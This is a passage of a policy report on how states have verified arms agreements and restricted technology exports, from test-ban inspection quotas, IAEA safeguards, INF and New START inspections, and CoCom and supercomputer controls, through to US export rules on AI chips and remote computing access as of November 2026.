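Protests made nuclear testing a political problem. President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But an agreement needed a way to catch cheats. In 1958 experts from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Small underground tests look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

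The two sides then argued for years about how many inspections to allow. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, went back to two or three at the end of 1962, and refused an American proposal of seven in February 1963. President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. At one point the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought he had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

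The number of inspections allowed greatly affected the chance of visiting the site of a hidden test. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 tremors and inspectors had chosen sites at random, they would have had a 68% chance of visiting at least one test site under a quota of 20, 31% under a quota of seven and 14% under a quota of three. Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious sites, but they would still have had to find evidence there.

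US Air Force analysts had also overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. If there were only 50 ambiguous tremors a year, 10 inspections would have given about the same coverage as 20. Secrecy within the US government thus made a compromise harder, even though that government was asking for openness.

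Khrushchev called the inspectors spies. The charge was partly propaganda, but Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His refusal illustrates the transparency–security trade-off. On July 15, 1963, he withdrew even his offer of two or three visits, according to a telegram from the American envoy quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

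The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Eleven days later Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told Americans that the treaty prohibited "only those tests that we ourselves can police". The ban worked because the fallout that made the public fear these tests most also made them hard to hide from other governments.

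The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Strontium-90 in baby teeth declined sharply afterward, according to *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (2023). But the arms race continued. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, and the superpowers made underground testing routine. Some of these underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, and Washington and Moscow avoided criticizing each other publicly over it, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The treaty largely dealt with the public's distrust of the technology but did not reduce the two governments' distrust of each other.

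### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. The inspectors begin with something like a bank audit. For each part of a plant, they work out

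$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock}).$$

The measured gap is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error, so the IAEA needs to know how large a gap would matter. It uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material that it can't rule out someone making a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

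Large plants make this difficult. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and measures it to within 1%, its annual account could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Monthly accounts would reduce the uncertainty to less than 7 kg each, but small errors in the same direction would still add up. The significant quantity may also be set too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut it by a factor of about eight, to about 1 kg of plutonium.

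Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again at every visit. It doesn't stop anyone from opening the container.

Countries accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and partly because they wanted reassurance about their neighbors. The rules protect commercial secrets, and a state can reject individual inspectors. West Germany and Japan still worried that inspection would disadvantage their industries, so the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty it covered only selected facilities,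 under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" often overlook that the agency mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons and has never checked the arsenals of the powers that kept them.

Iraq showed the weakness of auditing only what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for bombs, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that they had had no right to inspect.

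In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for tiny traces of undeclared work. Such sampling can expose even carefully hidden activity. In 1992, before the protocol existed, laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had misstated how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea then refused inspectors access to two waste sites, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the cheating early enough for other countries to act, but no one stopped the weapons program.

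Inspection can also stop because of what other countries do. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites that the agency had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended its cooperation. The attackers had their own intelligence and didn't need the agency to locate the sites, but other governments may still conclude that opening a site to inspectors will not protect it.

### The missile factory at Votkinsk

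The INF Treaty let Americans and Soviets inspect each other directly. Their earlier arms control agreements had relied largely on satellites for verification. At the signing, Reagan quoted the Russian maxim "trust, but verify", which Gorbachev said Reagan repeated at every meeting (Reagan, 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, with each other's inspectors watching. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspectors first checked the declared numbers at 133 sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American. Each side could then make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

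Official counts of the inspections differ. The fact sheet lists 851 by the United States and 540 by the other side. But International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) gives 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties, which add up to 851. The second version is almost certainly right. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 459 American inspections by June 1994, not counting the permanent monitoring at the factory. The treaty allowed 80 more short-notice visits after that, which would bring the total to 539.

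A total ban made checking easier because finding a single missile proved a violation, whereas under a limit of, say, 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would have to know where the other 99 were. Votkinsk was still hard to check because the Soviet Union had assembled its banned SS-20 missiles there and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which looked similar from outside. Up to 30 Americans therefore lived outside the factory gate and checked what came out, while Soviet monitors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans could also X-ray the railcars that carried the missiles. They didn't need to enter the workshops, so the Soviet Union could keep most of its manufacturing secrets.

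The X-ray machine caused the worst quarrel. In March 1990, Secretary of State James Baker personally protested in a dispute over its use, probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty until then, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Within weeks, the two sides settled the dispute by adjusting the machine and its procedures to meet Soviet concerns while keeping the capabilities the treaty allowed, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty had also set up a commission in Geneva where the two sides could raise such disputes.

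Gorbachev's change of policy was essential. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, as the Defense Department recounts. The United States had proposed inspections almost anywhere on short notice, but it scaled back that proposal in August 1987, partly because a total ban needed less checking and partly because American agencies and companies didn't want Soviet inspectors at sensitive sites. A government may demand very intrusive inspection because it expects the other side to refuse.

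Inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew on August 2, 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented the breach, because the treaty had given inspectors access only to declared sites and a violator could have worked elsewhere. But after 2001 neither side could routinely inspect the other's sites to settle a dispute.

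### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive program in 1969, and many officials thought that germ weapons had little military value and that nobody could verify a ban. A ban is hard to verify because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and a small sample can grow into a large stock within days.

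The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had stopped its own program. That belief suited people whose careers depended on the Soviet program, but inspections would have made it harder to hold.

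The United States, Britain and Russia began visiting each other's biological sites in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed before Russia opened its main military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspections would expose biodefense work and drug companies' secrets without catching cheats. Both objections had some force, and together they imply that any inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal too much.

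Chemical weapons pose a similar problem because many ordinary factories could make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, nevertheless has an international inspectorate in The Hague with several hundred employees. The inspectorate routinely inspects weapons sites and chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country.

The negotiators made this acceptable with a procedure called managed access. Before inspectors enter a sensitive room, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample tests to banned chemicals, so inspectors don't learn a company's recipes. It can also let them choose some buildings at random instead of opening them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. Chemical companies helped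 work out the rules, and Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites to see what visitors would learn.

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. The record on undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2018, after Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, Britain blamed it for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

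No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may fear retaliation, or they may think that a skilled cheat could clean up before inspectors arrived. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. The convention is therefore strong evidence that rivals can protect secrets during routine visits, but much weaker evidence that managed access would work against a government determined to hide something.

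### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it while covers hid their design. They could also use a radiation detector to confirm the host's declaration that an object was non-nuclear. Both countries had large arsenals and equal rights, so neither exposed itself much more than the other.

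The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. They extended the treaty in 2021, but after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, and President Putin suspended its participation in February 2023. He cited Western military support for Ukraine, including what he said was help with attacks on Russian bomber bases. If Russia believed this, it had an obvious reason to keep American inspectors away from those bases.

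In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. His offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor, and American and Russian inspectors have not returned to each other's nuclear bases. China has never accepted foreign inspection of its nuclear weapons. Inspectors can still enter all three countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA can visit the civilian nuclear facilities that each has opened to it.

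### Conditions that recur

In the more successful cases, inspectors counted or identified objects and didn't have to judge what a government intended. The consultants of 1946 had considered inspection hopeless because it would require judging intent. Successful inspectors also worked under rules that limited what they could see. A gate, a cover or a test that detects only banned chemicals limits what an honest state has to reveal, and the military or industry concerned often needs this assurance before it will agree to inspection.

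Satellites and other national means of detection made inspectors' work easier. An inspector at a missile base did not have to search all of Russia, because a large secret deployment would have been hard to hide from space. Iraq's enrichment program and the Soviet germ laboratories were much harder to recognize from outside, so it was not enough to audit declared sites, as inspectors did in Iraq, or to have no inspectors at all, as in the Soviet case.

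A state's strength also seems to affect whether it accepts inspectors, though the evidence is mixed. Khrushchev refused them when his arsenal was weak, and Gorbachev accepted them after the Soviet Union had caught up. But the Soviet Union already had rough nuclear parity under Leonid Brezhnev in the 1970s, and his treaties to limit long-range missiles relied on satellites rather than inspectors. Parity probably made inspection less dangerous for Moscow, but inspection also required a leader who wanted better relations.

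These conditions come mostly from agreements that states signed, which is a biased sample. Governments may have signed only where they didn't much want the weapon or could easily do without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. This fits the test ban, which left underground testing open, and to some extent the chemical convention, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons years earlier. It fits the INF Treaty less well. Both countries destroyed modern missiles they had recently deployed at great expense, although each kept long-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets.

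The failures also show that favorable conditions aren't enough. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments both wanted a full test ban, and their experts had agreed on much of the science, but they couldn't agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. New START covered weapons that could be counted, gave both sides equal rights, and had well-tested procedures and a decade of experience behind it. Inspections still ended when the United States and Russia were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine.

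## What happened when one bloc denied technology to another?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Unlike inspections, these restrictions did not need Moscow's consent. They slowed the Soviet Union but never cut it off from the technology. The restrictions lasted while there were few suppliers and those suppliers agreed about the danger. When the United States acted without that agreement, much of the business went to other suppliers.

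### A gentlemen's agreement in Paris

CoCom had no treaty and probably no written founding agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress. It began work in January 1950 with seven members and grew to include Japan and almost all of NATO. Members had no legal duty to obey its decisions. They kept its work secret, partly because some European governments might have had to leave if forced to defend it at home.

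Its members kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which covered civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed to ban sales of some of these products, limit the quantities of others, and monitor how buyers used the rest. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958.

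*'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (Førland, 1991) points out that the Western embargo aimed to weaken Soviet military power, not to make Moscow change its behavior. Members still had to decide what contributes to military power. One official might ban only weapons parts, while another might ban subsidized grain because it frees Soviet resources for the army.

At first the United States had enormous leverage over its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. In 1951 Congress passed a law threatening to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but Washington never carried out the threat. By the mid-1950s the trade was worth more than the aid, yet the allies stayed in CoCom. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment*, the best-known history of CoCom, argues that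 the allies were willing to sustain an embargo on militarily useful goods but, outside the Korean War years, not economic warfare against the whole Soviet economy.

### Exceptions and quarrels

A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception, which every member had to approve. In 1977 CoCom handled 1,087 requests and rejected only 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. It submitted 419 of the requests itself, and CoCom rejected none of them. Governments often didn't submit sales they expected others to block, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that the controls were weak. The figures for American objections and requests help explain why other members suspected Washington of using security as an excuse to protect American business.

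Computers made up most of the approved exceptions by value, and one proposed sale caused a quarrel. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French company got the contract instead, so the Soviet Union still got a computer. Carter reversed his decision the next year.

American law also required foreign companies to get Washington's permission before reselling American goods, even from one friendly country to another. In 1982 President Reagan went further and tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within months. The allies took such rules as a sign that Washington distrusted them almost as much as it distrusted Moscow.

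### The Academies' study of 1987

The National Academy of Sciences' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) examined the whole system. Its panel included a former secretary of defense and two former heads of the National Security Agency. One chapter, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, calls CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". The weakest point was resale through third countries. Some neutral countries had agreed to control goods they imported from CoCom members, but they mostly did not control similar goods they made themselves.

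*Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* is more critical of controls that the United States imposed alone. The panel accepted these only as a stopgap during negotiations or in rare, critical cases. Washington was also slow to drop controls that had stopped working. The law required the Commerce Department to lift controls on products that the Soviet bloc could get elsewhere, but in four years its officials completed 20 assessments and found only three such cases. The Pentagon could in effect veto these findings, though the law gave it no such power. It didn't answer when the panel asked why low-level products such as some memory chips mattered militarily.

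The study estimated that the controls had reduced American companies' sales by $9.3 billion and US employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. These figures probably overstate the net loss, since some of the workers and factories could have made other things. They also leave out the controls' benefit, which nobody could measure. The panel considered a full comparison of costs and benefits "infeasible" because companies and the government hadn't kept the data.

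Some press reports made the study sound more critical of the controls than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported a finding that the controls had not significantly improved national security. But the panel also wrote that leaks to the Soviet Union would have been "considerably worse" without the Pentagon's recent efforts. Its complaint was that the controls led to lost business and damaged alliances. The Pentagon rejected even that complaint, and Stephen Bryen, one of the officials in charge of the controls, said the panel's recommendations would "unwind what is a very effective program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987).

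### Toshiba, Kongsberg and a sledgehammer

A few months later, news broke of a sale that made the panel's advice much harder to follow. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had delivered eight machines for milling ship propellers to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms company, had supplied the computers that guided the cutting tools. The most advanced machines could move along or around nine axes at once, which let them cut large curved blades smoothly and accurately. Such blades make a submarine quieter, partly because fewer bubbles form and collapse around them.

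The companies had disguised the machines as simpler models that CoCom allowed. Toshiba's own inquiry described secret meetings, silenced whistleblowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The motive it gave shows why export controls depend on companies believing that their competitors obey them too. In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine had refused a similar Soviet order on legal grounds, and a rival company had benefited.

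American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear, but the timing gives reason for doubt. Before the scandal, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Soviet navy had started concentrating on quieter submarines about ten years earlier. Machines delivered in the 1980s can't explain the start of that effort, although they could have helped it. Toshiba claimed the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the same work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

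The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) gives a plausible reason for the Soviet purchase: a spy ring led by John Walker, a former US Navy officer, had revealed to Moscow how noisy Soviet submarines were. If so, espionage led the Soviets to seek technology that an illegal sale then partly supplied. The Academies' panel had warned that export controls can't stop spies, who obtained much of the most valuable technology the Soviet Union acquired.

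In June 1987, before it was settled how much the machines had mattered, the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's products. That summer several members of the House smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The anger was about trade as well as submarines, because the United States had a large trade deficit with Japan and was already in a dispute with it over computer chips. In January 1988 allied governments agreed to enforce CoCom's rules more strictly while shortening its list of controlled products. According to the press report *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, they hoped this would dissuade Congress from punishing Toshiba.

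The trade act of August 1988 was milder than the Senate's ban but still severe. For three years, it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market and their parent companies from most US government contracts. It also required penalties for future foreign violators whose sales substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc. By contrast, a Tokyo court had fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or about $16,000.

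The scandal gave lawmakers named companies, a military threat that voters could picture, and a deadline in the form of a trade bill already before Congress, none of which years of general warnings about leaks had provided. Multinational Monitor (1987) observed that it had weakened the reformers' campaign, though the 1988 act still eased licensing for trade among allies. Japan, which quiet diplomacy had not moved, responded to American anger by adopting the far stricter enforcement that a later National Academies study describes.

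### Supercomputers under guard

Export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for controls on computing power. In the mid-1980s, only American and Japanese companies sold the most powerful machines, so the two governments could control the market by themselves. They agreed on common export conditions and revised them in 1991.

Like today's chip rules, the controls needed a number for computing power. The United States used composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processing unit, the calculation was roughly

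$$\text{performance} = \text{speed} \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{\text{bit length}}{96}\right).$$

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. In 1991 the two governments set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS.

A buyer in a country that Washington didn't fully trust had to accept a security plan. The plan could limit the computer to approved users and purposes, bar people of certain nationalities, ban remote connections, and require logs of every job. The supplier might have to keep staff on site to watch for misuse. These safeguards combined denial with inspection, but only the buyer had to accept inspection.

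In the mid-1980s, India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, one of the leading American supercomputers. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was friendly with the Soviet Union. The United States refused to sell it that model but offered the less powerful X-MP/14 for forecasting the monsoon. India accepted, and the machine arrived in 1988 under rules that restricted its use to weather and related research.

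That same year India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputer, with a budget of about 300 million rupees for three years. Its engineers linked many small processors, called transputers, that a British company sold commercially, instead of trying to copy a Cray. In 1991 they completed the PARAM 8000, which had a theoretical peak of about a billion operations per second, more than the X-MP/14. But it was harder to use because programmers had to divide each problem among the processors. India's weather forecasters still bought another Cray in the 2000s.

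The American refusal thus helped produce a competitor, but not an equal substitute. It also did little to stop the Indian nuclear program, which had designed the 1974 device with far weaker computers and tested more bombs in 1998. The safeguards on the Cray may have worked perfectly, but they covered only that machine and couldn't prevent weapons work that didn't require it.

Linked processors were a problem for the whole policy. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), the computer scientist Seymour Goodman and his colleagues argued that a threshold is useful only if it is higher than the performance buyers can easily get from uncontrolled products and lower than the performance that important military work requires. Once uncontrolled products can do that work, no useful threshold exists.

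Washington raised its limits repeatedly as that range moved. In 1995 it required a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia. By early 2002 the limit for the same countries was 190,000, having doubled almost every year. Congress slowed the adjustments by ordering extra checks on sales above 2,000 MTOPS, after the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license in 1996. By 1999 a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded that figure.

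### Satellites and the Cox Report

In the 1990s American companies launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets because they were cheap. In February 1996 a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after liftoff and killed people in a nearby village. Insurers wanted to know why, and Loral helped with the Chinese investigation. Hughes, another American company, had given similar help after an earlier failure. Ballistic missiles use much of the same technology as space rockets, so advice on making one more reliable can improve the other.

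A House committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox investigated and released a declassified report in May 1999. The committee concluded that the companies had given China missile-related know-how without the required licenses, and that China had stolen American nuclear weapon secrets. Both companies later paid penalties to settle with the government. Scholars at Stanford University argued that the report contained errors and conclusions its evidence didn't support.

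Congress passed strict satellite controls in October 1998, while Cox's committee was still at work, though the committee's report is often credited with them. From March 1999, the law treated every commercial satellite and its parts as weapons, regardless of capability or buyer. The report then made it politically risky to relax those rules. As in the Toshiba case, Congress legislated on suspicion, before anyone had established how much damage the transfers had done.

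America's allies didn't adopt the same restrictions. The French company Alcatel developed satellites it marketed as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of them. By the American aerospace industry's figures, the US share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

The controls explain only part of that fall. Demand collapsed around 2000 after several satellite phone and internet ventures failed, European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors, and the 1990s had been an unusually good period for American companies. In a US government survey, American space companies attributed to the controls about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, around 1% of their revenue. That figure could be too high because the companies had a reason to blame the rules, or too low because the survey missed customers who never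 asked for an offer. The damage was probably worse for small parts suppliers than for large companies, which could rely on Pentagon contracts.

Congress relaxed the law in January 2013, after the Pentagon and the State Department concluded that many commercial satellites no longer needed to count as weapons. Most of them moved back to the lighter Commerce Department rules in 2014. The change reflected industry lobbying and a worry that the controls were weakening the companies that supplied America's military. Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there. By then China was building communications satellites for other countries, including Nigeria and Venezuela.

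### What made denial last

The four cases differ most in who else could supply the technology.

| Case | Other suppliers | Allied support | Target's alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial technology for the Soviet bloc | Several neutral countries | Broad, with quarrels over scope | Spies, smugglers, its own weapons industry | Delay and leaks for four decades |
| Propeller milling machines | A few companies | Formal, but poorly enforced | Possibly older French machines | Illegal sale succeeded |
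| Supercomputers for India | Japan | Close | Clusters of ordinary chips | Smaller Cray under guard, then a domestic machine |
| Satellites and launches for China | European companies | Little | European satellites, its own industry | Lost American sales, with the China ban still in force |

Allied unity depended on a shared fear of Soviet access to advanced Western technology. The Academies' panel found that members often disputed CoCom's methods but did not seriously disagree that such access was a military threat. After that threat disappeared, members dissolved CoCom in March 1994 and two years later replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales.

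Even a united group loses control of a product as more countries learn to make it. A CIA paper from the early 1980s attributed the loosening of CoCom's lists to growing Soviet ability, the allies' wish to trade during détente, and new suppliers outside the committee. The panel added that it is impractical to control goods made and sold in huge volumes, such as personal computers, and wanted a shorter list for that reason.

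Fast technical change makes a delay more valuable to the bloc imposing it, because a country that is five years behind in computers is several generations behind. But it also makes any fixed limit obsolete sooner and gives officials less time to notice. The Soviet Union fell behind in this way after it chose in the late 1960s to copy the IBM 360, a line of computers that IBM had announced in 1964. The copies went into production in the 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next line. Part of that lag came from the Soviet decision to copy and from a weak civilian industry, so CoCom's export controls were not the only cause.

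### The case for delay alone

The panel described CoCom's aim as denying technology to Moscow "or at least" delaying access to it, so CoCom's defenders didn't need to show that it kept anything from Moscow forever. A delay gives the side that is ahead time to develop the next weapon or a defense against the current one. It also forces the other side to spend money stealing or reinventing what it could otherwise have bought.

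Two official-sounding numbers suggest how large the benefit would have to be. A 1985 Pentagon report estimated that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defense budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, an advocacy paper. These were the costs of technology that had leaked despite the controls, so they don't measure what the controls saved. But if the controls cost $9.3 billion a year, they would have paid for themselves by preventing further losses of between a fifth and a half of that amount:

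$$\frac{9.3}{50} \approx 0.19, \qquad \frac{9.3}{20} \approx 0.47.$$

That seems achievable for a system covering all advanced dual-use technology, and the true cost was probably below $9.3 billion. But the Pentagon had reason to make the leaks look expensive, and the panel thought the available data couldn't support a real comparison. The calculation also doesn't measure the value of controlling individual items. Controls on the best machine tools could have been worth several times their cost even if controls on ordinary memory chips were worth nothing.

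The strongest evidence that delaying a rival can be enough is that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without ever catching up in computing, so the West didn't need its lead to last any longer. Western leaders could not have known in 1950 that this would happen, and the collapse had many causes besides export controls. If a rival survives, denying it technology delays it only until it has built its own supply.

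## How did suspicion of China become American controls on AI chips, and have they worked?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, because officials fear that China would use them for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. The controls are part of the reason those companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Even so, Chinese AI models have usually stayed within a year of the best American ones, partly because Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the chips they couldn't buy. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those rentals too, and it is too early to measure the effect.

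### From chips to rented computing power

The rules of October 2022 required a license to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). But the rules covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

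In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also began requiring a license for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, so that a company in Beijing couldn't order through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in January 2025, would have gone much further. It sorted countries into tiers and required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that governments in the middle tier would resent depending on American goodwill for their AI plans. The rule has never been enforced, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

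President Trump then relaxed the controls on China itself. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and the total TPP of its shipments to China can't exceed half the total for shipments of the same product to American customers. The government also collects a 25% duty on foreign-made chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

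This was a large concession. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy until then, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The 25% duty is also hard to defend on security grounds, because it doesn't make an H200 in China any less dangerous. And BIS still normally refused licenses to Chinese companies that wanted the same chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, where American officials presumably have more influence than in China.

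Some exporters thought that the retreat from the Diffusion Rule had also ended the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned companies abroad. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the restriction still applied. The guidance let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

### The rule of November 2026

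None of this clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new computing power in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand under contracts of five to seven years. They could also legally have rented it in the United States. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

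On November 16, 2026, BIS changed this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or will do so. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of more than 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips concerned:

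$$\text{aggregate TPP} = \sum_i (\text{number of chips of type } i) \times (\text{TPP of type } i).$$

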